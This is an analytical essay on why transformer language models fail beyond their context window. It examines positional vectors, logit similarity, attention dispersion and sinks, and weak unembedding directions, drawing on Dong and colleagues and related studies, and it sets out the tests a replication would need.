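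The result inside the window is what one would expect from a model trained on text cut at arbitrary points. TL-NoPE's positional vectors differ between positions in its upper layers, yet the logits are nearly identical. This contrast may come partly from the choice of measure, so it doesn't establish that the output matrix filters position out. Dong and colleagues showed the differences between the vectors with principal component analysis, which subtracts the mean, while cosine similarity keeps it. If the mean vector is ten times as long as the positional basis, two positions with exactly opposite bases still have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

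Dong and colleagues trained five other versions of TinyLlama, with different position encodings and attention patterns, and ran all six on inputs of 8,192 tokens. Perplexity stayed stable in two of them. One had no position encoding and let each token attend only to the latest 80 tokens. The other used RoPE with a 512-token attention span. In these two models, the positional vectors past the context window stayed close to those inside it. In the other four, including the ALiBi model, the vectors changed rapidly after position 2,048 and perplexity rose.

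This correspondence holds across six models, but it concerns the vectors, not the logits. Dong and colleagues report the vocabulary projection only for TL-NoPE, which failed. Projecting the positional vectors of the two models that kept working would provide a control. If their logits also changed past position 2,048, that would show that a change in positional logits is sometimes harmless.

### The same test on three more models

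TinyLlama is small, and retraining a RoPE model without RoPE might leave it with unusual positional vectors, so Dong and colleagues repeated the measurements on two mainstream models, Llama-3-8B and Yi-9B. They also trained a new model, TL-NoPE-new, from scratch without position encoding. They tested a fourth model, Qwen1.5-7B, inside the context window but give no results for it beyond the window.

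The table collects the figures that Dong and colleagues report, with $C$ for the length of each model's context window.

| | Llama-3-8B | Yi-9B | TL-NoPE-new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | RoPE | RoPE | none |
| Context window ($C$) | 8,192 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Perplexity at $C$ | 6.74 | 7.08 | 11.75 |
| Perplexity at $2C$ | above 1,000 | 102.58 | 351.49 |
| Similarity of positional vectors at $2C$ | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
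| Logit similarity, 0 to $C$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit similarity, $C$ to $1.5C$ | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Logit similarity, $1.5C$ to $2C$ | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Attention to initial tokens, 0 to $C$ | 0.467 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Attention to initial tokens, $C$ to $1.5C$ | 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.02 |
| Attention to initial tokens, $1.5C$ to $2C$ | 0.005 | 0.056 | 0.0006 |

Logit similarity fell beyond the context window in all three models and kept falling as the text got longer. Models with lower similarity also had higher perplexity, with Yi-9B doing best on both measures and Llama-3-8B worst. The models rank in the same order by increase in loss, which was about 2.7 nats for Yi-9B, 3.4 for TL-NoPE-new and more than 5.0 for Llama-3-8B.

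That match is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of three models agree one time in six. The ranking also depends on the text. On PG-19, TL-NoPE-new's perplexity rose only from 29.0 to 110.7 between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, an increase of about 1.3 nats in loss, half of Yi-9B's increase.

### How large the change is

A similarity of 0.97 sounds like almost no change, but it can involve a good deal of movement in individual logits. For two logit vectors of the same length with cosine $c$,

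$$\frac{\text{typical change in a logit}}{\text{typical size of a logit}} = \sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

where "typical" means the root mean square over the vocabulary. The ratio is 0.24 for Yi-9B's similarity of 0.97, 0.45 for TL-NoPE-new's 0.90 and 0.49 for Llama-3-8B's 0.88. If the typical logit has a size of 3, a typical token in Yi-9B moves by about 0.73, enough to double its odds against a token that stays put. In Llama-3-8B it moves by about 1.47, which changes the odds by a factor of 4.3. Some of this movement may be a shift common to all tokens, which softmax ignores.

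The same assumption allows a rough estimate of how much the shift alone could raise the loss. Adding the shift to a working model's logits would raise the expected loss by at most half the shift's variance, if its values were scattered over the vocabulary like random draws from a normal distribution. This limit is 0.27 nats for Yi-9B, 0.90 for TL-NoPE-new and 1.08 for Llama-3-8B, far below the actual increases of 2.7, 3.4 and more than 5.0 nats.

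This calculation means that the similarity figures alone don't establish that the positional shift is big enough to explain the failure. It doesn't refute Dong and colleagues, because they report no logit sizes and doubling the assumed size quadruples the result. A shift that singled out frequent words could also do much more harm than a random one.

### Why Yi-9B's vectors changed most and its logits least

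The model whose positional vectors changed most had the smallest change in its logits. Yi-9B's positional vectors had the lowest similarity, at 0.24, but its logits had the highest, at 0.97. TL-NoPE-new's vectors changed least, with a similarity of 0.71, yet its logits changed more than Yi-9B's. This is the opposite of what one would expect if unfamiliar positional vectors damaged predictions through the output projection.

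One possible explanation is that the two rows of the table describe different vectors. The logits come from the last layer, but Dong and colleagues do not state which layer the vector similarity comes from. Elsewhere in the paper, they average such similarities over all layers. Yi-9B's positional vectors could change a lot in the middle layers and much less in the last.

The output matrix responds more strongly to some directions in the hidden state than to others. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) orders these directions by their singular values, which measure how far a unit step along each direction moves the logits. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) points out that the logit lens overlooks parts of the hidden state along the weakest directions. A positional vector could therefore change a lot along weak directions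 and leave the logits almost unchanged.

A moderate difference in how much the output matrix amplifies each direction can produce Yi-9B's two cosines. For example, if a hidden state with two coordinates is $(1, 0.78)$ inside the window and $(1, -0.78)$ beyond it, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.24. If the output matrix amplifies the first coordinate 6.3 times as much as the second, the cosine between the logits is 0.97.

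The strongly amplified coordinate might not affect prediction either, since it could raise every token's logit by the same amount. Dong and colleagues do not mention centring the logits to remove such a shift, so the differences between tokens' logits could have changed much more than Yi-9B's 0.97 suggests.

Whichever explanation is right, the similarity of positional vectors is a poor guide to the effect on the vocabulary. Yi-9B raises a more basic problem for the argument, because its perplexity rose fourteenfold while its positional logits kept a similarity of 0.97. Either a small change in this similarity can be very harmful, or most of the harm came from something other than the positional part.

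### Whether the shift is a cause or a symptom

Dong and colleagues infer from the changed logits that out-of-distribution positional vectors can damage the predicted distribution and so degrade performance. But the projection tracks the model's average output, so the positional logits must change whenever the outputs go wrong in a way that many texts share. The experiment would therefore have given the same kind of result even if the positional vectors had not caused the failure.

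Past the context window, the positional logits changed in all four models tested, which ranged from about 1 to 9 billion parameters and included models with and without RoPE. In the three models with published figures, the change grew with distance from the window. The failure therefore has a component that doesn't depend on the text. If the errors had been specific to each text and cancelled in the average, the positional logits would have stayed the same while perplexity rose sharply.

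Dong and colleagues also ran a causal experiment, in which replacing the positional vectors at an early layer of TL-NoPE (layer 4) lowered its perplexity on long inputs. But a change there can act through all the later attention layers, so the experiment doesn't test whether the final positional vector does harm by raising or lowering the logits of particular tokens.

### Attention fails at the same lengths

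The obvious alternative explanation is a change in attention. Dong and colleagues found that attention sinks, the high attention given to the initial tokens, collapsed at the point where perplexity rose. Between 1.5 and 2 times the window length, this attention fell to 8% of its in-window value in Yi-9B, 1% in Llama-3-8B and 0.4% in TL-NoPE-new. Xiao and colleagues found with Llama 2 that losing the sinks can be enough to severely damage a model's performance.

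In TL-NoPE-new, however, the sinks had nearly gone before most of the drop in positional logit similarity. The initial tokens lost 88% of their attention between $C$ and $1.5C$, when similarity was still 0.97. Perhaps the loss of the sinks takes a while to affect the average output, or perhaps a different fault in attention matters more.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, proposed such a fault. They trained their own TinyLlama without position encoding, again with 1.1 billion parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens. In a model like this, the embedding and feed-forward layers compute the same thing at every position, so attention is the only place where length can make a difference. They measured how widely attention is spread by its entropy,

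$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The entropy is zero when all the weight is on one token and $\log i$ when the weight is even. Averaged over heads, it turned sharply upward at the same length as perplexity did. The model's attention was spreading out over too many tokens.

Wang and colleagues then tested this by multiplying every attention score by 1.2 before the softmax, without changing the trained weights. A token that originally scored 5 points higher than another now gets about 400 times its attention weight, instead of 148 times. On PG-19 at 4,000 tokens, perplexity fell from 326.9 to 16.0, close to the unmodified model's 14.6 at 2,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, a factor of 1.2 did little, leaving perplexity at 513.7, but a factor of 1.5 reduced it to 45.3.

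This is strong evidence that dispersed attention is a large part of the failure, because nothing directly changed the positional part of the final hidden state. Positional vectors may still contribute, since the same adjustment repaired them along with the attention and the predictions. When Dong and colleagues applied the same factor of 1.2 to TL-NoPE, the positional vectors at up to 4,096 tokens came to resemble a stretched version of the ones inside the window, with an average similarity of 0.98, and perplexity was only 1.42 higher than normal.

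The two accounts are hard to separate because positional vectors help determine where attention goes, and attention in turn produces the positional vectors of later layers. On this view, an unfamiliar vector at an early layer could well start the failure, but the final positional vector would still be mainly a result of that failure.

More recent work finds the same spreading of attention under several position encodings. *Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding* (2026) tested small models on finding a target passage in a long text. In a model with 160 million parameters, attention entropy at the layer responsible for retrieval rose from 0.54 at 2,048 tokens to 0.90 at 4,096, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even attention. With the standard encoding, attention on the target passage fell from 0.043 to 0.003. Retrieval beyond the context window fell to zero or nearly zero with every encoding.

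### Length can shift an average without a position signal

The term "positional" may also be misleading. In a decoder-only model, a token at position 4,000 can attend to 4,000 tokens, counting itself. Averaging hidden states over texts at that position captures any effect of having that many tokens to attend to, even if nothing in the model represents position.

Li, Boduljak and Zhou studied this effect in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025), using tasks where order is irrelevant, such as finding the largest item in a set. They trained a one-layer transformer on sets of up to 16 items and tested it on sets of up to 16,384. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 20.8%. As the sets grew, the attention outputs varied less from one set to the next and their mean drifted away from its value in training, so the later part of the network received inputs unlike those it was trained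 on.

This model's average hidden state drifted as length increased because the model was averaging over more items. An investigator could easily mistake the drift for a positional effect, even though the task gave the model no use for order. Applying layer normalisation to the attention outputs reduced the drift and modestly improved accuracy, from 44.2% to 49.2% at 4,096 items.

The toy model is much simpler than Llama-3-8B, with a single attention head and none of the additive updates of a full transformer. However, Li and colleagues found the same loss of variance in the first attention layer of Llama-3.2-1B, even on ordinary sentences of lengths that occurred in training. It is unknown whether the drift persists to the last layer of a large model, and how much of the change in positional logits it could explain.

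### Different causes in models with and without RoPE

The models in the table may have failed for different reasons. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared how well models of 345 million parameters, all trained with a window of 8,192 tokens, found facts placed in long texts.

With RoPE and full attention, the model found a single fact every time at about 8,000 tokens and never at 16,000. At that length, RoPE's slower rotations had reached angles that never occurred in training. Hu and colleagues then applied YaRN, which slows the rotations to keep their angles within the range seen in training and also sharpens attention slightly. Accuracy at 16,000 tokens rose from 0% to 99% without retraining.

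Hu and colleagues found signs of a different problem in a model without position encoding, which has no rotations to correct. They used HiLS, an architecture in which each token attends to nearby text and to a limited number of chunks selected from the rest. As training went on, probes recovered absolute position inside the window more accurately, with their error going from 40% to 47% below that of a constant guess. The model's average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128,000 tokens. They call this positional overfitting, meaning that the model comes to rely on position patterns that hold only inside its window.

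This supports part of what Dong and colleagues argue, since it links positional information in hidden states to failure on long inputs in models without position encoding. It also weakens the evidence from Llama-3-8B and Yi-9B. Both use RoPE, so unfamiliar rotations could have disrupted their attention first, which then changed their positional vectors. Logit similarity fell in models with and without RoPE, which suggests that it does not distinguish between these causes.

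Dispersed attention is not a complete explanation either. Native Sparse Attention, one of the architectures Hu and colleagues tested, limits how much text each token can attend to. Its attention entropy changed by only 0.31 nats between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, compared with 2.64 for full attention with the same position encoding. It still lost most of its ability to find facts, because it rarely ranked the right block of text first.

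### What a replication would need to report

Dong and colleagues report similarities between whole sets of logits but never name a token. The most useful missing information is which tokens' logits rose and which fell, because the published figures fit two explanations. If common words rose in every model, a failure to retrieve earlier text would be the most likely cause. If the tokens that rose were obscure fragments that hardly occur in any text, a distortion in the hidden state would be more plausible.

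It is also unclear what the similarity figures compare. All three models have a reported logit similarity of exactly 1 inside the window. This could be a rounded average over pairs of positions, or it could be 1 by definition because the logits inside the window serve as the reference. If it is 1 by definition, only TL-NoPE's heat map would support the finding that positional logits are constant inside the window.

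The final normalisation in these models is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its scale and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The division does not change the vector's cosine with another vector, but the weights can, so leaving out the normalisation can change the cosine. Averaging the hidden states before normalising them instead of after can also change it.

No released code settles these questions. In the checklist with the published paper, Dong and colleagues state that they provide only short PyTorch listings of their two methods for extending the context window, which do not include the projection. They also did not release the models they trained, and they report no error bars.

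No one appears to have replicated the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent work, Hu and colleagues measure attention entropy, retrieval and how well probes recover position, but they do not project anything onto the vocabulary. The experiment would be easy to repeat, since the weights of Llama-3-8B and Yi-9B are public.

A replication could also record where the positional logits and the perplexity each begin to change. The model that Wang and colleagues trained without position encoding kept a nearly normal perplexity up to about 2,400 tokens, some 20% past its 2,048-token window. If its positional logits changed at 2,048 tokens, while its predictions were still good, the change would be harmless at first and could not merely reflect failing outputs. If the logits held steady until 2,400 tokens and then changed together with perplexity, the change would look much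 more like a result of the model's failure.

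## What the output weights pass on to the vocabulary

Once training ends, a model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix stay the same for every text and every position. These weights determine how strongly each direction in the final hidden state moves each token's logit, so they limit what a positional vector can do to the vocabulary. For a model with LayerNorm, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes the logit of token $v$ as

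$$z_v = \frac{\tilde{w}_v^\top h}{\sigma(h)} + w_v^\top \beta$$

where $w_v$ is the token's row in $W_U$, and $\tilde{w}_v$ is the same row after multiplying its coordinates by $\gamma$ and subtracting their average. The first term depends on the hidden state $h$. The second is a fixed score for each token, identical in every text and at every position.

### A preference for common words at every position

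Tokens with a very negative fixed score tend to get low probabilities, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues deleted $\beta$ from the four sizes of GPT-2 to find out what these scores do. They ran each model on 5,000 web texts, averaged its predicted probabilities and measured the KL divergence between this average and the word frequencies in the training corpus.

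| | GPT-2 small | medium | large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from word frequency, with $\beta$ | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| KL divergence without $\beta$ | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Perplexity with $\beta$ | 19.4 | 14.6 | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| Perplexity without $\beta$ | 65.9 | 21.3 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Rank correlation of fixed scores with word frequency | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

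Without $\beta$, GPT-2 small gave rare words too much probability and common words too little, and its perplexity more than tripled. GPT-2 XL barely changed, although its fixed scores correlate with word frequency almost as strongly as GPT-2 small's. A projected vector can therefore rank tokens by frequency and still have little effect on the predictions, and this may also be true of a positional vector whose top tokens are all common words.

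Even without $\beta$, the average prediction of GPT-2 XL stays close to the word frequencies, so most of its preference for common words must come from the hidden states. Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and TinyLlama use RMSNorm and have no $\beta$, so their entire preference must come from the hidden states. This preference is probably mostly in the mean vector, since the model needs it at every position, but Kobayashi and colleagues did not test this.

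A shared preference, whether it comes from $\beta$ or from the mean vector, adds the same large component to the logits at every position, which moves their cosine similarity towards 1. This effect may contribute a lot to the similarity of 1 that Dong and colleagues report inside the window. If that figure is a rounded average, the true value could be 0.995. With logits of typical size 3, a typical token's logit could then still differ by 0.3 between two positions, which changes its odds by 35%.

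### Splitting the output matrix into directions

Singular value decomposition lists the directions in the hidden state in order of how strongly the output matrix amplifies them:

1. Multiply each column of $W_U$ by the matching coordinate of $\gamma$.
2. Subtract the average row from every row, because softmax ignores a shift common to all tokens. Call the result $W$.
3. Find the direction in the hidden state along which a step of length 1 moves the logits furthest. This is the first singular direction, $v_1$. The distance the logits move is its singular value, $\sigma_1$, and the pattern of increases and decreases over the vocabulary, scaled to length 1, is $a_1$.
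4. Repeat the search among directions at right angles to those already found, until none remain.

The first step is necessary because the split between $\gamma$ and $W_U$ is arbitrary. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that multiplying a coordinate of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by any nonzero number and dividing the matching column of $W_U$ by the same number leaves every logit unchanged. Only the product of $\gamma$ and $W_U$ therefore reflects the model's behaviour.

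For a positional basis vector $m_t$, and leaving aside the division by the scale, the decomposition gives

$$W m_t = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top m_t)\,a_i$$

In words, measure how far $m_t$ extends along each direction, multiply by that direction's strength, and add up the resulting patterns.

For example, a toy model with two coordinates and three tokens could have a $W$ with rows $(2, 0.5)$ for "tea", $(2, -0.5)$ for "coffee" and $(-4, 0)$ for "piano". The first singular direction is the first coordinate, with a singular value of 4.9. A step along it raises the logits of both drinks and lowers the logit of "piano". The second direction is the second coordinate, with a singular value of only 0.71. A step of the same size along it has a smaller effect, raising the logit of "tea" and lowering that of "coffee".

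In real models the first singular value is often far larger than the rest. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports first and second values of 410 and 107 in Google's Gemma-2-2B, 135 and 23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 22 and 11 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The highest-scoring tokens on GPT-OSS's first direction are punctuation and words such as "and" and "the". *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) reports a single large singular value in Llama 2, with a direction that closely tracks token frequency.

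Gemma's first direction could well follow the same frequency scale, even though its top tokens are old spellings with the long s, such as "Monſieur". These spellings are rare, and Miyashita lists only the tokens at one end of the direction. Because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, that may be the rare end. Miyashita also decomposed the stored matrix without the first two steps, which makes the sizes hard to compare between models.

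If one direction dominates, the cosine between two positions' logits mostly measures whether they agree along that direction. The cosine would change clearly if the positional vector moved toward common words past the context window, but hardly at all if the vector changed the model's choice between "tea" and "coffee".

### Directions that the output matrix nearly ignores

At the other end of the list, some directions have almost no effect on the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the singular values of GPT-2 small's output weights drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th of 768 directions. The hidden state can therefore change in about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on any logit. These directions form a near-null space, since a matrix's null space is the set of directions it maps to zero.

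Song and Zhong estimated that GPT-2's positional basis has about 11 dimensions, averaged over layers. The basis is therefore small enough to fit entirely inside the near-null space. If it did lie there, its projection onto the vocabulary would be almost zero at every position. Whether any of it does is unknown, because Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons, not positions.

Each neuron in the last feed-forward block multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the hidden state. A few of these vectors are unusually long but barely affect the logits when projected onto the vocabulary. Training penalises large weights, so the model would probably not keep these vectors if they did nothing. Stolfo and colleagues call the neurons with these vectors entropy neurons and found that they write almost exclusively into the near-null space.

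To find out how such a neuron has its effect, they held its activation at its average value and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They did this twice, first letting the final normalisation recompute its scale and then freezing the scale at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For the entropy neurons of GPT-2 small, freezing the scale removed about 80% of the effect. The figure was similar in Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

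Baroni and colleagues provide independent evidence that these neurons act through the scale. The neurons became inactive in their versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm's variable division.

Training choices probably affect the size of the near-null space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest among the ten or so smallest. Results about GPT-2's ignored directions may therefore not apply to models trained without dropout.

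### How an ignored component can flatten the prediction

The indirect route through the normalisation follows from a short derivation. Split the final hidden state into a part $s$ that the output matrix reads and a part $n$ that it maps to zero. The two are at right angles, so under RMSNorm, with $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{rms}(s+n) = \sqrt{\frac{\|s\|^2 + \|n\|^2}{d}}$$

The ignored part adds nothing to the numerator of the logits but increases the denominator:

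$$z = \frac{W(s+n)}{\mathrm{rms}(s+n)} = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{W s}{\mathrm{rms}(s)}, \qquad T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\|n\|^2}{\|s\|^2}}$$

Every logit shrinks by the same factor $T$, as if the sampling temperature had been raised. If $n$ is as long as $s$, then $T$ is 1.41 and odds of 100 to 1 become 26 to 1. If $n$ is three times as long, the same 100 to 1 odds become 4.3 to 1. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change, but the prediction gets flatter. As $n$ grows without limit, the tokens approach equal probability and perplexity approaches the size of the vocabulary.

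With LayerNorm, however, the fixed scores from $\beta$ do not shrink, so as $T$ grows, the prediction approaches the one those scores alone would give. In GPT-2 small, the fixed scores follow word frequency, so an ignored component would push the model's predictions toward common words rather than a uniform distribution. This fits another result from Stolfo and colleagues, who found that entropy neurons in GPT-2 small had a larger effect on how far predictions were from word frequencies than the neurons that directly raise or lower the scores of common words.

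A positional vector could affect the logits this way without showing up in the usual projection. If the positional part grew along ignored directions past the context window, the logits of every text would shrink in a model with RMSNorm. If they shrank by a similar factor, the average logits would still have a cosine similarity near 1 with those inside the window, while perplexity rose. Projecting the positional part with the frozen scale would give zero. If the context component already extends along an ignored direction, a positional part pointing the opposite way would instead shorten the state and make the model more confident.

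Recording the length of the final hidden states and the entropy of the predictions at each position is an easy way to check for this, but Dong and colleagues report neither. The unusually high variance that Baroni and colleagues found in GPT-2 occurs at the first token and at end-of-text markers, so it isn't evidence of a change at late positions.

Flattening is unlikely to fully explain failures on long inputs. It doesn't change which token ranks first, so it is hard to see how it could cause the complete loss of retrieval that Hu and colleagues found in a RoPE model. But it could account for part of a rise in perplexity. It would be a strong candidate if a model's perplexity rose while its top choice was still right as often as before.

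### The weakest directions and the first token in Llama 2

Directions with little effect on the logits can also matter because later layers use them. Cancedda sorted the singular directions of Llama 2's output matrix into 20 equal-sized bands, from strongest to weakest, and removed bands from the hidden states after one layer at a time. The test used 405 English prompts totaling 13,268 tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter model, removing the weakest band after an early layer raised the loss sharply, by more than removing the same number of random directions.

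The reason is the attention sink. After a few layers, a feed-forward block adds a very long vector to the state of the start marker, and this vector, which lies almost entirely in the weakest band, attracts the surplus attention. When Cancedda kept the weakest band but removed the five bands just above it, a quarter of all directions, after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

To test whether the weakest band had any other important function, Cancedda swapped part of each hidden state with the same part of the state at the same position in a different text, instead of deleting it. The start marker's state is identical in every text, because the causal mask prevents it from drawing on anything later, so the swap changed every state except that one. With swapping, keeping the weakest band intact brought no sudden improvement in the loss. The improvement returned when the deletions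 affected only the start marker. Cancedda concludes that the band mainly serves the attention sink.

This is good evidence that text-specific information in the weakest band matters little in the middle layers, but much weaker evidence about positional information. The states were swapped between two texts at the same position, so the swap preserved whatever a position contributes to the band in every text. Later tokens could carry useful positional information there that the swap would not reveal.

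The experiment also narrows down why attention sinks collapse past the context window. The start marker's state is the same however long the input is, so the sink vector can't have changed at position 4,000. The cause must be the later tokens' queries or, in a RoPE model, the rotations applied to queries and keys.

In the last few layers of Llama 2, feed-forward and attention blocks erase the sink's long vector and then replace it with one that encodes the model's prediction for the first word of a text. A projection from a middle layer would show none of this, because the state there is still acting as a sink.

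When every input begins with the same start marker, the positional vector at position 1 is the entire hidden state and the context component is zero. Projecting this vector onto the vocabulary therefore gives the model's actual prediction for the opening word. The logits at this position should legitimately differ from those at position 1,000.

Even this effect may have little to do with position itself. Xiao and colleagues' account of Llama 2's training data implies that start markers could appear anywhere in a window, so the model probably learned to predict opening words from the marker. One could separate the effects of the marker and position by placing a marker at position 1,000 and comparing the logits there with those at position 1.

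### Small changes in logits that change the prediction

Weilun Xu's *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* shows that the weakest directions also affect predictions directly, not only through attention or the final scale, and that this direct effect is surprisingly large. The study covered seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web texts of 128 tokens and examined the final hidden state at the last token. Xu used 512 of the texts to compute averages and the other 1,024 for the measurements.

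Xu compares two ways to measure a change in the logits. Let $\delta_v$ be the change in token $v$'s logit, $p_v$ the token's original probability and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The logit distance $D$ and the Fisher term $F$ are

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v<w} (\delta_v - \delta_w)^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v<w} p_v\,p_w\,(\delta_v - \delta_w)^2$$

$D$ is the squared distance between the centred logits, and for small changes $F$ is approximately the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Both add up how much the odds change between every pair of tokens, but $D$ counts all pairs equally and $F$ weights them by probability.

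The toy model shows how much $D$ and $F$ can differ. With a hidden state of $(1, 0)$, "tea" and "coffee" each have a probability of just under 50% and "piano" has 0.1%. A small step of length $\varepsilon$ along the strong direction gives a $D$ of $24\varepsilon^2$ and an $F$ of $0.02\varepsilon^2$. The same step along the weak direction moves the logits far less, with a $D$ of $0.5\varepsilon^2$, but changes the prediction more than five times as much, with an $F$ of $0.12\varepsilon^2$.

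To test whether real models behave this way, Xu also divided the singular directions into 20 bands. In each text, Xu replaced the part of the hidden state within a band with its average over the 512 other texts. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement within eight random sets of directions and rescaled those changes to the same length as the change within the band.

In all ten models, changes in the weakest band moved the logits less than random changes of equal length did: $D$ was 0.09 to 0.29 times as large. Yet the KL divergence and the increase in loss were several times larger than for the random changes. The top token changed in 25–48% of texts, depending on the model, compared with 10–29% for the random changes. In most other bands, the change in prediction per unit of logit distance stayed within about a factor of two of the random level.

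The explanation is the same as in the toy model. The weakest band contains 5% of the directions but several times that share of the difference between the rows of the two likeliest tokens. Pairs of tokens drawn according to their average probability also differ far more in this band than pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, so most of this excess is common to likely tokens in general.

Most of the excess loss from removing the weakest band, compared with random changes, came from the most affected tenth of texts. In the median text, removing this band raised the loss about as much as random changes did. The weakest directions are also not the most important overall. In nine of the ten models, removing the strongest band raised the loss at least as much, by 0.96–1.75 nats compared with 0.17–1.23 for the weakest.

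These results are compatible with GPT-2's near-null space, because a weak direction can still affect the prediction. In Xu's models, the mean squared singular value in the weakest band is still 31–41% of the average over all directions. Only the Qwen models had a few directions close to zero. Leaving those out raised the effect in the KL divergence from about 4 times the random level to about 8, because they had added length to the change but had almost no effect on the prediction.

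Some apparent counter-evidence also comes from HARP, a method for detecting hallucinations that removes the weakest 5% of directions. Its developers reported that the top-ranked tokens mostly stayed in place. Xu repeated the removal in Llama-3.1-8B with different prompts and scoring, and the top token stayed the same in only 47% of texts, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length.

Cosine similarity has the same weakness as $D$, so Yi-9B's similarity of 0.97 past its context window could reflect either a harmless change or a serious one.

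### Applying the test to positional vectors

Xu did not apply the test to positional vectors. The experiment replaced each band of the hidden state with its average at the same position, the 128th token, in other texts. That average is the positional vector of that position, restricted to one band, so the replacement removed the context component and kept the positional part. The results therefore show that the weakest band matters for the part of a prediction that depends on the text, but they don't show how much of the positional part is in that band.

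Adapting the test would be straightforward. For a model with a window of 2,048 tokens, an investigator could average the normalised final states at positions 1,500 and 3,000 and take the difference:

$$\Delta = p_{3000} - p_{1500}$$

Adding $\Delta$ to the normalised states of new texts at position 1,500 gives them the positional part of position 3,000 and leaves their context components unchanged. The model still works well at position 1,500, so any damage would come from $\Delta$ rather than from a failure of attention. The logits change by $W\Delta$ in every text, so $D$ is a single number. $F$, the KL divergence and the change in loss vary between texts because they depend on which tokens were already plausible.

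Comparing $\Delta$ with random vectors of the same length would show whether it does more harm than its size alone would suggest. Comparing it with the difference between two positions inside the window, such as 500 and 1,500, would show how much change the model tolerates in normal use.

Xu found that near the end of the network, the weakest band held 1.5 to 6.6 times its proportional share of the variance in hidden states between texts. Random error in an average over texts will be concentrated in the same band, so the comparison between random halves of the texts is especially important there.

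The whole test should then be repeated with $\Delta$ added before the normalisation, so that the model recomputes the scale. The difference between the two runs measures the effect of the indirect route. In Xu's experiments, recomputing the scale changed little, raising the KL divergence relative to random changes by at most 21%. A positional vector with a large component along ignored directions could behave quite differently.

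For Yi-9B, this would show whether the final positional vector directly causes the increase in loss despite the similarity of 0.97. It would if $\Delta$ lay mostly in the weakest band and adding it raised the loss by about the 2.7 nats seen at twice the window length. If adding it barely raised the loss, the cause would have to be elsewhere, most likely in information that attention had failed to bring into the hidden state.

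## What happens to predictions when positional components are removed or replaced

The output weights limit how much a positional vector can change the vocabulary scores. To find the actual effect of positional components, researchers delete or replace them in a running model and measure how its predictions change. Some effects are very large. In one model, deleting the positional part of only four tokens made the predictions useless. But the published interventions all act before or inside attention, so they don't show that position changes the predictions directly through the output matrix.

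### Deleting parts of the first four tokens

Dong and colleagues found that after the first layer of their TinyLlama models, only about the first four tokens have clearly distinct positional vectors. The vectors of later tokens are nearly alike at that stage and become distinct in higher layers. This suggested that later tokens get their positional information from the first four, through attention.

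To test the idea, they split the value vectors of the first four tokens the same way as the hidden states, then deleted one part or the whole value. This doesn't change that layer's attention weights, but it does change what every later token receives. The table gives perplexity on RedPajama text after each deletion. TL-RoPE is the version of TinyLlama that kept RoPE during the additional training.

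| | Nothing deleted | Whole value | Positional vector | Positional basis only | Context component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL-NoPE | 7.56 | above 1,000 | above 1,000 | above 1,000 | 8.20 |
| TL-NoPE-new | 11.03 | 224.74 | 263.53 | above 1,000 | 11.66 |
| TL-RoPE | 6.06 | 11.98 | 12.28 | above 1,000 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 16.27 | 17.20 | above 1,000 | 17.6 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 8.03 | 37.92 | above 1,000 | 42.27 |
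| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 9.51 | 217.13 | 8.09 |

TL-NoPE needs the positional vectors of the first four tokens to work, but their context components hardly matter. When those positional vectors were deleted, the positional vectors of tokens past position 256 had a cosine similarity of −0.18 with the original ones, so the model's whole representation of position had collapsed. Deleting the positional vectors of tokens 4 to 256 raised perplexity only to 13.36, although that range has about 60 times as many tokens.

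A model with RoPE also gets positional information from the rotations, and it depends much less on the first four tokens. Removing those tokens' positional vectors doubled TL-RoPE's perplexity, an increase of 0.7 nats in loss. The positional vectors of later tokens kept a similarity of 0.85 to their original values.

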